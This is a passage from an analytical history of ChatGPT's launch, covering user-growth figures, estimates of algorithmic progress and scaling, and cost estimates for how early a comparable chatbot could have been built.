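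Accounts also differ on how long the sprint lasted. In Rachitsky's *Inside ChatGPT*, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, says it took ten days from the decision to the launch. Roose counted thirteen days, and The Verge two weeks. They may have started counting from different meetings. None of these figures covers all the work of building ChatGPT, since Kim said that much of the system was ready when the sprint began. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and spent much of the sprint trying to provoke harmful answers.

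### The night before, and the bets

The evening before the launch, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, put ten difficult questions to the model. Mark Chen, later the company's chief research officer, recalled on an OpenAI podcast (2025) that Sutskever found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Chen said this led to a real debate about whether to launch. Some people also wanted to train the model for two more weeks. Turley's team kept the product simple and left out conversation history, which became the first feature users asked for. At about the same time, they shortened the name from "Chat with GPT-3.5" to "ChatGPT".

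OpenAI did not treat ChatGPT as a completely new risk, because customers had been using GPT-3.5 for months. Its limited tests suggested that the chatbot was somewhat safer and more factual than existing models, Schulman told Heaven. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, said that "everybody at OpenAI" had tried to break it. But many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch, according to a 2023 Atlantic report quoted by Willison. Leike was probably exaggerating, or people had tested the chatbot without knowing when it would go public.

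The nonprofit's board wasn't told of the launch in advance, according to its own members. Helen Toner, a director at the time, testified in the 2026 Musk trial that the board had learned of ChatGPT from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Shivon Zilis, another director, said the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reported. Toner described the episode as part of a pattern of secrecy, though a small research preview might not seem worth a board's attention.

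Staff expected a small audience. In one internal poll, most guesses ranged from 10,000 to 50,000 users, and when somebody suggested a million, colleagues called it wildly optimistic. The Atlantic described a betting pool on first-week users in which the highest guess was 100,000. There may have been two polls, or someone may have misremembered. Altman later said he had expected about a tenth of the response.

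### A million, 30 million or 100 million

ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. Brockman soon tweeted that it had reached two million, and Altman asked him to delete the tweet because boasting about such growth seemed unwise.

Two months after launch, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day, according to two people with knowledge of the figures who spoke to Roose. Teo, in *ChatGPT just turned one*, attributes the much more famous figure of 100 million users in two months to Similarweb, a company that estimates traffic to other companies' websites. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a note on Roose's article, trusted the 30 million figure more because Similarweb relied partly on data from browser extensions. The two figures may also measure different things, since people can visit a website without opening an account. Either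 would make ChatGPT one of the fastest-growing consumer products up to that time, as Instagram took nearly a year to reach 10 million users.

ChatGPT had 30 million users and five million daily visits, so at most 17 percent of its users came on a typical day. That is not very far from the 10 percent among OpenAI's testers, though the test group was tiny. The testers' lukewarm response may have been a reasonable forecast of how often people would use ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not foresee how many would try it.

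Many of them also stayed or came back. The Verge reported 300 million weekly users in December 2024. The Information (2026) put the number close to a billion by mid-2026.

### Was only the interface new?

Several of ChatGPT's makers have said that it was barely more capable than earlier models. Schulman told Heaven that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference, and Leike said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. On this view, the chat page must explain ChatGPT's success, since developers had already been able to use the technology without causing a sensation.

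But for most of that time developers had text-davinci-002, which was trained without reinforcement learning or the dialogue training. Text-davinci-003 is the better comparison, but the public had hardly any time to respond to it before ChatGPT arrived. Schulman thought adding a chat page to it would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT. He said it was good at writing and poetry but less accurate about facts and its own limits.

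Those weaknesses matter more in a public product than in a benchmark. A multiple-choice exam doesn't test whether a model responds to an unclear request with a question, keeps applying a correction or makes clear that it can't send an email, so two models can get similar scores even if one is much easier to use. Fedus said the conversational data had "a big positive impact", although he too avoided calling the model a fundamental advance.

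Meta's BlenderBot 3 also had a free chat page but failed, which is evidence that the interface alone does not explain ChatGPT's success. The two models differed in too many ways to tell which improvement mattered.

OpenAI could have separated the model from the page with an experiment. It would have given new users free access to one of two models, through either the developers' Playground or the chat page, and counted how many returned a week later. With invented results, it might have looked like this:

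| Share of users who return | Playground | Chat page |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 5% | 15% |
| ChatGPT's model | 8% | 30% |

Here the page adds 10 percentage points with the older model and 22 with the newer one, while the newer model adds 3 points in the Playground and 15 on the page. If the real results followed this pattern, it would make little sense to ask what fraction of ChatGPT's success was due to the interface, because each improvement made the other more valuable. Adding text-davinci-003 to the test would show how much conversational training contributed beyond reinforcement learning on instructions.

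Measuring the effect of price would require a separate test, such as giving some users a small free allowance and others an unlimited one. Free access was probably important, and OpenAI's customers could not easily copy it. Altman put the computing cost of a conversation at "single-digit cents". If each of the five million daily visits was one conversation, OpenAI spent between $50,000 and $450,000 a day. At the API's price of 22 cents for ten short exchanges, another company would have paid $1.1 million a day for the same traffic. Documents seen by Kahn projected that OpenAI would have just under $30 million in revenue in 2022 and a net loss of $544.5 million, so investors were in effect paying for the public's conversations.

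ChatGPT also launched without a waiting list, which Turley has counted among the accidental decisions that mattered. GPT-3's early users had needed OpenAI's approval, and a waiting list in December 2022 might have stopped people from trying ChatGPT while their friends were still talking about it. Sign-up records from countries where OpenAI opened access later could help measure the effect of such a delay.

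Timing is the hardest factor to isolate, because nobody can release the same chatbot to the same public twice. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at Microsoft's Build conference earlier in 2022 and attracted almost no attention, but that was a demonstration, whereas people could use ChatGPT themselves at home. Image generators may have made the public more curious about AI by November. If so, people who had tried one should have signed up for ChatGPT sooner than otherwise similar people who had not, which a survey in the first weeks could have checked.

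## What the steps have in common: ideas, engineering and compute compared

| Step | First statement of the idea | First strong result | First product use | Label | What it waited for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2014 (attention), June 2017 (attention without recurrence) | June 2017 | By July 2019, in a code completer built on GPT-2 | New idea | Somebody to drop recurrence |
| GPT models | 2015 (pretrain, then fine-tune) | June 2018 | By July 2019, in the same product | Engineering, then scale | The transformer, then compute |
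| Scaling laws | December 2017 | January 2020 | June 2020, through GPT-3 | New idea | Compute for many test runs |
| Money and machines | 2018 (splitting a model between its layers) | September 2019 | June 2020, through GPT-3 | Engineering, scale | Investors |
| Rival models | May 2020 | December 2020 (Gopher) | 2021 | Scale | Money, and proof that it worked |
| Paid access | July 2019 (a plan to license) | June 2020 | June 2020 | Release decision | A model worth paying for |
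| Instruction tuning | June 2018 | January 2021 on OpenAI's API, September 2021 in print | January 2021 | Engineering | Large models and varied requests |
| Human feedback | 2009 | June 2017 for robots, September 2020 for text | January 2022 | Engineering | Language models worth tuning |
| Google's chatbots | By January 2020 | January 2020 (Meena) | Early 2023 (Bard) | Release decision | Management's approval |
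| ChatGPT's launch | May 2019 (a public text box for GPT-2) | 2022, in private tests | November 2022 | Release decision | A tuned model, then a decision |

The labels are judgements, and several rows could reasonably have a different one. But all the technical ideas in the table were public by the end of 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The later steps were usually a bigger model or the money to train one.

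Dates don't show how much each step improved the models. For pretraining, at least, researchers have tried to measure that.

### How much compute an idea saves

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 2 × 10¹⁹, the new method's gain is 5. More generally, the gain f satisfies

loss of the new method with C / f = loss of the old method with C

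where C is the old method's compute.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated such gains from 231 models that other researchers had published between 2012 and 2023. They took the Chinchilla formula and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

effective N = N · e^(a × years), effective D = D · e^(b × years)

The best-fitting values of a and b imply that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight to nine months, but the uncertainty is large. Ho and colleagues gave a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14 months in the first version of their paper, and a 90 percent interval of about 2 to 22 months in the conference version.

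They also divided the improvement between pairs of models into a part due to scale and a part due to better methods. To do this they added the factors in every possible order and averaged what each one contributed, a technique from game theory called Shapley values. They credited scale with 60 to 95 percent of the gains. The range is wide partly because it covers different periods, as these figures from the first version show:

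| From | To | Scale | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Decoder-only transformer, 2018 | 79% | 21% |
| Decoder-only transformer, 2018 | GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |
| Decoder-only transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
| Decoder-only transformer, 2018 | Gopher | 87% | 13% |

Scale accounts for roughly nine tenths of the improvement in models after the transformer. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. On these figures, the age of scaling had begun by the time of GPT-2.

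The second row is less convincing. It attributes only a fifth of the improvement to better methods, even though the network's design changed completely between 2016 and 2018. The formula spreads improvement evenly over time, so it can't show a sudden jump. When Ho and colleagues added a separate term for the transformer, they estimated its gain at 7.2, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7.

A rough comparison of GPT-1 and GPT-3 gives a similar result. OpenAI's training compute rose about 3,800-fold between the two, over nearly two years. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months, better methods would have added a factor of about 8. Since the two models had the same basic design, most of that gain would have to come from better text and training settings.

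### The objection about who spends more

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that this approach treats all laboratories in a given year as equally skilled. But some have better methods than others, and a laboratory may decide how much to spend after seeing how good its methods are.

The bias could be large. Controlled experiments give an exponent for data of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the time trend divided by this exponent, so if the exponent is nine times too small, the estimated rate is nine times too high. With the correction, a halving time of eight months would become six years.

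Whitfill called this a first-pass estimate, and Ho and colleagues attributed the low exponent to the size of the models in their data. The error could also be in the opposite direction. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was 45 percent a year, the estimation method gave 16.5 percent when laboratories with better methods tended to use more data, and 93 percent when they tended to use less. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho acknowledged that the objection was potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

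### When the gain grows with compute

In a study that first appeared in November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues trained their own models instead of fitting a trend to other people's results. They compared small LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, along with a "retro" transformer that lacked several refinements from after 2017. The modern and retro transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so those refinements gave a small, fixed saving. The gap between the transformer and the LSTM widened. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

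They then extended the curves to a typical large budget of 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, each share is a share of the logarithm of the total gain. At a budget of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the estimated total gain is about 20-fold.

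This makes it hard to separate the effect of an idea from the effect of scale. Suppose a new design has a gain of 10 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1,000 at 10²² (invented numbers). A laboratory adopts it and changes nothing for five years except its compute budget, which grows ten-thousandfold. Anyone who compares its latest model with the old design each year will see the gain rise by a factor of 100 and may conclude that the laboratory keeps finding better methods, when it has only added compute. But calling the extra hundredfold "scale" isn't quite right either, because the same compute would have achieved much less with the old design.

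Steven Byrnes uses a similar example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) to argue that the eight-month halving time is mostly "a weird artifact" of how Ho and colleagues measured progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the size of the effect with figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Between 2017 and 2025, the gain was 21,400-fold with compute growing as it actually did, and 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

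The measured yearly gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The series' advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, so the yearly gain is zero.

The estimate of 352 also helps with the question of what money could have done without the transformer. By the definition of the gain, an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would match a transformer trained with

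1.3 × 10²² / 352 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

which is less than half of GPT-1's compute. An LSTM as good as GPT-3 would have needed at least 352 times GPT-3's budget. At the rental prices that put GPT-3's final run at $5 million to $11 million, that comes to roughly $2 billion to $4 billion. OpenAI could not have paid that in 2020. If the estimate is anywhere near right, the transformer was indispensable on any realistic budget, even though most of the measured improvement after 2018 came from scale.

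### Small models and a narrow yardstick

Nobody has trained an LSTM close to that size. Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and their largest LSTM had about 20 million. Ho noted that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the researchers had to extend the curve across about five powers of ten. A small error in its slope would change the 352 a lot. The ranking is less sensitive to the slopes. When the researchers changed the difference between them by 25 percent either way, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the gain. They also warned that hardly anyone has studied how to tune large LSTMs, and that better settings might narrow the gap.

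The 3.7 figure for Chinchilla is based on the assumption that developers followed the 2020 formula until 2022 and the corrected one afterwards, but OpenAI made GPT-3 smaller than the 2020 formula implied. Byrnes suggests that the correction took two years because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of better training text from that of better methods, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test it. Beren argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gains that remain after accounting for compute.

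Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer text gave a gain of 12 and newer recipes a gain of 3.7. The result suggests that OpenAI's work on choosing web pages deserves more credit than it usually gets. But Patel and his co-author suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room for mediocre text, so the result doesn't show that data mattered three times as much as design for GPT-3.

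Measuring progress by the compute saved in reaching a given loss leaves out more than half of the ten steps. Splitting a model across chips saves no arithmetic, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1 at best, yet OpenAI couldn't have trained GPT-3 without it. Patel and his co-author likewise think the main contribution of model research in general was to make larger amounts of compute usable.

The gain from tuning depends even more clearly on the measure. Tuning doesn't make a model better at predicting web text, so it has no gain by that measure. But OpenAI's contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3, so by their judgement tuning was worth more than a hundredfold increase in size. Offering a model on a free web page has no compute-equivalent gain on either measure.

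Benchmarks measure something a little closer to what users want. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used them to estimate that efficiency rose four- or fivefold a year, depending on which family of models was used for calibration. But the estimate assumes that the gains don't depend on scale, which the paper didn't have enough data to test.

### Three years or eight

The familiar figure of five and a half years runs from the transformer paper to ChatGPT. Other choices are just as defensible:

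| Starting point | To the GPT-3 API, June 2020 | To the Copilot preview, June 2021 | To ChatGPT, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, September 2014 | 5.8 years | 6.8 years | 8.2 years |
| Pretraining followed by fine-tuning, November 2015 | 4.6 years | 5.6 years | 7.1 years |
| Transformer, June 2017 | 3.0 years | 4.0 years | 5.5 years |

The time a new network design takes to bring in revenue is probably best measured from the transformer to the API, which gives three years. The time from a published idea to a product that ordinary people use is better measured from 2014 to 2022, which gives over eight years, or about thirteen if the count starts with the 2009 work on human feedback.

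People choose both the start and end dates in hindsight. In June 2017 nobody could know that this translation paper would become the starting point, and ChatGPT is usually the end point because it became popular. Ideas that led nowhere have no end date, so they never appear in such a table. A forecaster who treats five and a half years as typical is relying on a single case that was chosen because it succeeded.

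### What forecasters do with the lag

The five years between the Transformer paper and ChatGPT often come up in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some researchers think that language models will never lead to AGI and that it needs a new kind of AI. If they are right, it matters how long a new idea would take to mature.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks says in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. The transformer took far less time, but the history fits his rule if it starts with the LSTM of 1997, which took nearly twenty years to reach Google's translator. Brooks also describes a gold rush after such a demonstration, with major new tweaks every six months or so, which fairly describes 2018 to 2022.

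Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, argued that even if somebody found the right new approach soon, it would be extremely unlikely to get from conception to working AGI within seven years. One reply was that what language models had achieved by 2025 would have sounded just as unlikely in 2018. Bouchard answered that those seven years of progress had still not produced AGI. Both points are sound. The progress of language models shows that an obscure method can improve enormously in seven years, but not how much improvement AGI would need.

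Others think the next wait would be shorter. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, which developers have now done. So a laboratory willing to bet on a new approach could give it enormous amounts of compute almost at once.

The same post estimates how long the new idea itself might take to appear, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If T years have passed since the last comparable breakthrough, the chance of a new one within t years is

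t / (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old when the post appeared in 2026, so the formula gives an even chance of a successor within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. The formula uses only the date of the last breakthrough, so its estimates depend on what counts as one. For instance, the post lists human feedback and chatbots under 2022, although the backflip experiment dates from 2017.

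The ten steps mostly support the claim about a shorter wait. A lack of money and machines delayed GPT-3, and human feedback wasn't much use until there were language models worth tuning. Today's laboratories have the chips, the software for splitting models across them, experienced staff and many paying customers. Some of this would help with almost any new approach, but software written for transformers may be less useful for a design that doesn't consist mainly of large matrix multiplications.

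A laboratory may have enough compute for a project and still not commit it. Google had enough chips for a GPT-3 in 2020 but had spread them over many projects. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that an idea whose advantage grows with compute may look unimpressive in a small test, or even worse than the existing method. In FLAN, for example, tuning made the smaller models worse at unseen tasks. A laboratory with more compute can run larger tests, but someone still has to choose which unpromising ideas to test.

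Three years now looks like a cautious guess for how long a new idea will take to go from paper to product, if it runs well on existing chips and learns from existing text. The years from 2017 to 2022 are a poor guide to how long an idea will take if it needs different hardware or a new kind of data.

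## How early could a ChatGPT-like system have been built?

The earliest date depends on what the builders know and what they already have. A ChatGPT-like system here means a chatbot that answers about as well as GPT-3.5 and costs little enough to run that a company could offer it free, as OpenAI did at a cost of a few cents per conversation.

| Scenario | Likely date | Assumption that moves it most |
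|---|---|---|
| Builders know everything published since, and have tens of millions of dollars | Late 2018 to 2020 | How well they could choose training text without later language models to help |
| Builders know only what people knew at the time, but spend more boldly | Early 2021 to early 2022 | Whether anyone would have paid for a successor to GPT-3 before GPT-3 had made much money |
| Companies release the models they had sooner | March 2022, or May 2021 with a weaker model | How good the first popular chatbot had to be |

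### A few people in 2018

John Schulman, who led the ChatGPT project, said in December 2025 that with full hindsight a few people could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019. He mentioned nanoGPT, a program one person wrote for training small GPT models on a single machine. TeamDay's *John Schulman* took this to mean that the obstacle was a lack of knowledge and conviction, not of computing power or people. The site has published two wordings of the remark, so the gist is more reliable than either quotation.

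A small model that Meta released in July 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, makes a good test of the claim. It has 8 billion parameters, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its training text as about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to

6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

or more than twice GPT-3's total. Nvidia's V100, the obvious chip to use in 2018, had a top speed of 125 trillion operations per second. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, got one V100 to train a language model at 30 percent of its top speed. At that rate the Llama run takes

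7.2 × 10²³ / (0.3 × 125 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 5.3 million hours

Training would take 76 years on a single machine with eight V100s, so nanoGPT is a misleading comparison. Finishing in six months would take about 1,200 chips. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the range used for GPT-3, that would cost $8 million to $16 million. OpenAI spent $30.6 million on cloud computing in all of 2018.

Changing the inputs changes the bill, in one case by a lot:

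| Assumption | V100-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens, 30 percent of top speed | 5.3 million | $8–16 million |
| Speed per chip that Nvidia reached with 512 V100s | 6.8 million | $10–20 million |
| The same, with a third more arithmetic | 9.0 million | $14–27 million |
| Twice as many tokens | 10.7 million | $16–32 million |
| A model like Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 4.4 million | $7–13 million |
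| Text so much worse that training takes 12 times the compute | 64 million | $96–192 million |

The third row accounts for how Shoeybi and colleagues saved memory, by discarding most of the intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass. This raises the six operations to eight, and their reported speed may include the repeated work. Larger clusters might also be less efficient. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* reports simulations in which the V100 loses efficiency faster than newer chips as training runs grow.

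Schulman's claim that a "few people" would have been enough is believable, since Meta's core team for OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, had 11 people. But they would have needed a quarter to a half of OpenAI's cloud budget for one training run, and more for experiments and mistakes.

### Does a small model match GPT-3.5?

Meta's report compares Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later version of the model behind the first ChatGPT. These are some of the scores:

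| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69.4 | 70.7 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 80.4 | 69.9 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 72.6 | 68.0 |
| MBPP EvalPlus (short programs) | 72.8 | 82.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 | 81.6 |
| BFCL (using other software) | 76.1 | 85.9 |

Llama is ahead on 8 of the 13 tests for which both have a score. Few models of its size do as well. Mistral 7B, which is nearly as big, scores 61.1 on MMLU and 40.2 on HumanEval. A model with 8 billion parameters has less room for obscure facts, which users ask about but these tests mostly don't cover. "About as good" is therefore fair for exams and programming, but probably overstates how well the model knows obscure facts.

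Llama 3's architecture would not have been an obstacle in 2018, because Meta used a standard transformer with minor changes. Meta attributed the model's gains mainly to better and more varied text and to more training. Gundlach and colleagues similarly estimated from experiments that, at 2017 computing budgets, switching from LSTMs to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 77, while the later refinements they tested cut it less than tenfold altogether. Knowing about the transformer would therefore have helped researchers most before June 2017, and advice about training text would have helped them most after that.

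### Choosing text without Llama 2

The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts almost the same loss for Llama, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, as for GPT-3, which scored only 43.9 percent on MMLU. The predicted losses are 2.02 for Llama and 2.01 for GPT-3. These predictions extend the formula far beyond the runs it was fitted to, but if they are roughly right, Llama's advantage over GPT-3 comes mostly from the choice of training text and the tuning.

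Even with hindsight, a 2018 team could not have copied how Meta selected data for Llama 3 and tuned its smaller models, because Meta relied on language models that did not yet exist. It gave its previous model, Llama 2, a description of good text and had it judge a sample of web pages. Smaller, faster models learned from those judgements and scored the rest. Meta picked out pages containing code and mathematical reasoning in a similar way. About 25 percent of the final mix was mathematics and reasoning, and 17 percent was code. During tuning, Meta used its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, to improve the smaller ones.

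The team could have paid people to judge the sample pages instead. It could also have copied another of Meta's filters, a simple program that learns to recognise the kind of page Wikipedia cites, or used Reddit votes as OpenAI did for GPT-2. Such substitutes can apparently be good enough. DeepMind trained Chinchilla before ChatGPT or Llama 2 existed to judge web pages, with less compute than Llama 3.1 8B, and it scored 67.6 percent on MMLU.

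There was enough text for a model like Chinchilla. In 2007 Google researchers trained a language model for translation on 2 trillion tokens, so Google had that much text eleven years before 2018. The model was a table of how often short sequences of words occur, with no neural network, so it isn't evidence of what a transformer would have learned. Teams outside Google could have used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Dolma* (2024) lists the sources of the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Meta's first LLaMA model, including Common Crawl pages from 2017 to 2020, public code from GitHub, Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. Some of that text is too recent for a team in 2018 to have used, and such a team might not have been able to collect 15 trillion tokens of comparable quality.

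The most expensive row in the cost table assumes that none of the substitutes helped. The factor of 12 comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which used small models to compare text collections from 2019 and 2025. Few organisations would have spent $96 million to $192 million on one training run in 2018. With A100s, which arrived in 2020, the same run might have cost $26 million to $51 million. But much of the factor of 12 must come from knowing which pages to keep, and someone with hindsight would have known that. Late 2018 or 2019 therefore seems more likely than 2020.

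### Memory, software and the cost of answering

At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model of this size takes 128 gigabytes of memory, not counting intermediate results. That would fill four V100s with 32 gigabytes each. Shoeybi and colleagues used eight V100s for each copy of their 8.3-billion-parameter model. They published their software in September 2019, but their method only added four exchanges of data between chips for each layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Someone who already knew the method could probably have written the software in 2018.

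Nvidia's model is the best evidence that Schulman was right about the hardware. It existed in 2019 and was slightly bigger than Llama 3.1 8B. But Nvidia trained it on only 157 billion tokens (300,000 steps, each using 512 texts of 1,024 tokens), about a hundredth of what Llama's training used. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the missing last word of a passage, it was right 66.5 percent of the time, a little below the best result before GPT-3. To get close to GPT-3.5, Nvidia would have had to train a similar model for nearly a hundred times as long, on better text, and then tune it, and in 2019 there was no obvious reason to do that.

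Running the chatbot would have been cheap. At half precision the parameters take up 16 gigabytes, so the model fits on one V100. The chip has to read every parameter from memory to write each token, and at 900 gigabytes per second it can write about 56 tokens a second. Ten replies of 100 tokens would take 18 seconds and cost 1.5 cents at $3 an hour, even if the chip served only one person at a time. A model like Chinchilla would need five V100s and cost about 13 cents for the same conversation. Serving about ten people at once, which is ordinary practice, would reduce that to a cent or two.

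### Older machines

Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, estimated how large a training run could have been on the GTX 580, a gaming graphics card. In 2012 researchers had used two of these cards for less than a week to train AlexNet, an image classifier that made neural networks popular again. The simulator, built at Epoch AI, calculates how efficiently chips of a given kind could share a training run, based on their speed, memory and network connections. It put the largest efficient three-month run on GTX 580s at 10²⁶ FLOP, about the scale of GPT-4. That run would have taken 16 million cards, which would have cost roughly $5 billion at $300 each.

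The Llama run is 139 times smaller. In proportion it needs about 115,000 cards, which would have cost some $35 million.

That price leaves out the servers, the network and the electricity, and the simulator assumes ideal conditions. Erdil and Besiroglu also had to guess some of its inputs, such as the delay in sending data between cards. Failures would also have been a serious problem. Meta restarted its OPT-175B run by hand at least 35 times in about two months on 992 chips. At the same rate per chip, 115,000 cards would force a restart roughly every twenty minutes. A team in 2012 would probably have spent years getting such a machine to work, and by then better chips would have been on sale.

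The pseudonymous blogger dynomight went back further, but with a more modest target. BlueGene/L, a $290 million IBM machine at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, was the world's fastest computer from 2004 to 2008. By November 2005 it could perform 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If GPT-2 took 10²¹ FLOP to train, the machine could have done it in

10²¹ / (2.8 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.6 million seconds ≈ 41 days

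Training a neural network seldom uses a machine's full speed. At 30 percent of full speed, the run would take 138 days instead of 41. The estimates dynomight collected for GPT-2's training compute range from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so at that speed the run could have taken from 26 days to eleven months.

There was probably enough training text in 2005, although one of the blog's readers doubted it. GPT-2 was trained on just 40 gigabytes, perhaps 10 billion tokens, and Google's translation model used 200 times as much in 2007. OpenAI chose GPT-2's text using votes on Reddit, which opened only in 2005, so developers would have needed another way to choose pages, which would have been inconvenient but manageable.

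Neither objection rules out a GPT-2 in 2005, but a chatbot like ChatGPT would have been impractical then. Even at full speed, BlueGene/L would have needed more than 80 years for the Llama training run.

### GPT-2 for $73

The cost of training a model as capable as GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years, according to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy put the original cost at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for a week at $8 an hour each. Karpathy's program nanochat can now spend three hours on eight Nvidia H100s, for about $73, and produce a model with a higher average score than GPT-2 on 22 tests.

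Those figures also provide a check on the cost of the Llama run. If GPT-2 took 10²¹ FLOP, a run 720 times as big would have cost $31 million at 2019 prices. The highest estimate of GPT-2's compute gives $12 million, and the lowest gives $163 million. The V100 estimate looks a little low by comparison, but not absurdly low.

Karpathy, in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, credits the saving to better chips, software, training methods and text. He doesn't say how much each contributed, but the chips' share can be roughly estimated. Training fell from 5,376 chip-hours to 24, a factor of about 220. An H100 has about eight times the top speed of a TPU v3 chip, which leaves a factor of perhaps 27 for everything else. Some of the new software works only on new chips, but most of the remaining gain came from knowledge. Someone with that knowledge in 2019 might have trained a GPT-2-level model for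 about $1,600.

StartledWatermelon, a commenter on an earlier reproduction of GPT-2 by Karpathy, objected to comparisons of this kind. The bill left out Karpathy's own time, and the commenter guessed that salaries for the original model had cost at least ten times as much as the computing. Karpathy had also reproduced only the model, without the exploration and failed experiments that went into finding it. This is a good objection to using the $73, or Schulman's claim, as evidence that OpenAI was slow, because a team with full hindsight doesn't have to repeat that research.

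### With only the knowledge of the day

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much that research reduced costs. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, it fell by a factor of about 500 from 2018 to 2024, and a team in 2018 would have needed $4 billion to $8 billion to match Llama 3.1 8B with the methods of the time. If the halving time is 14 months, the slow end of the range they first gave, the factor is about 35 and the cost is roughly $280 million to $570 million. Whitfill's correction would also lower the cost.

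Uncertainty was an obstacle as well as money. The blog Dynomight contrasts language models with the Moon landing. In 1961 American engineers knew roughly what they had to build, and everyone could see why it would matter. Around 2000, nobody knew how to make a language model much better, what that would cost or how good the result might be, so people moved in small steps. The blog imagines the ancient Romans, who had never bothered to explore the Atlantic, finding a chest marked as gold from an island there. Once they knew there was something to find, they might have learned to build better ships.

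OpenAI was already bold by the standards of its time, so GPT-3 probably couldn't have come much earlier. Cottier guesses that OpenAI finished training it in October 2019, only three months after Microsoft's first investment. A bolder laboratory might have gone straight from GPT-1 to a model of that size in the second half of 2018. It would have had to rely on Baidu's scaling curves while BERT was outperforming GPT-1.

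Time could also have been saved after GPT-3. OpenAI did not finish the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT until early 2022. It has not published how much compute that took, but a generous estimate seems to be the 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Google used for PaLM, eight times GPT-3's total. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports training a model of GPT-3's size on 1,024 A100s at 140 trillion operations per second per chip. At that speed, a PaLM-sized run would take 5 million chip-hours. About 4,000 A100s could finish it in 50 days, for $7 million to $15 million. Microsoft could have supplied those chips in late 2020 or early 2021.

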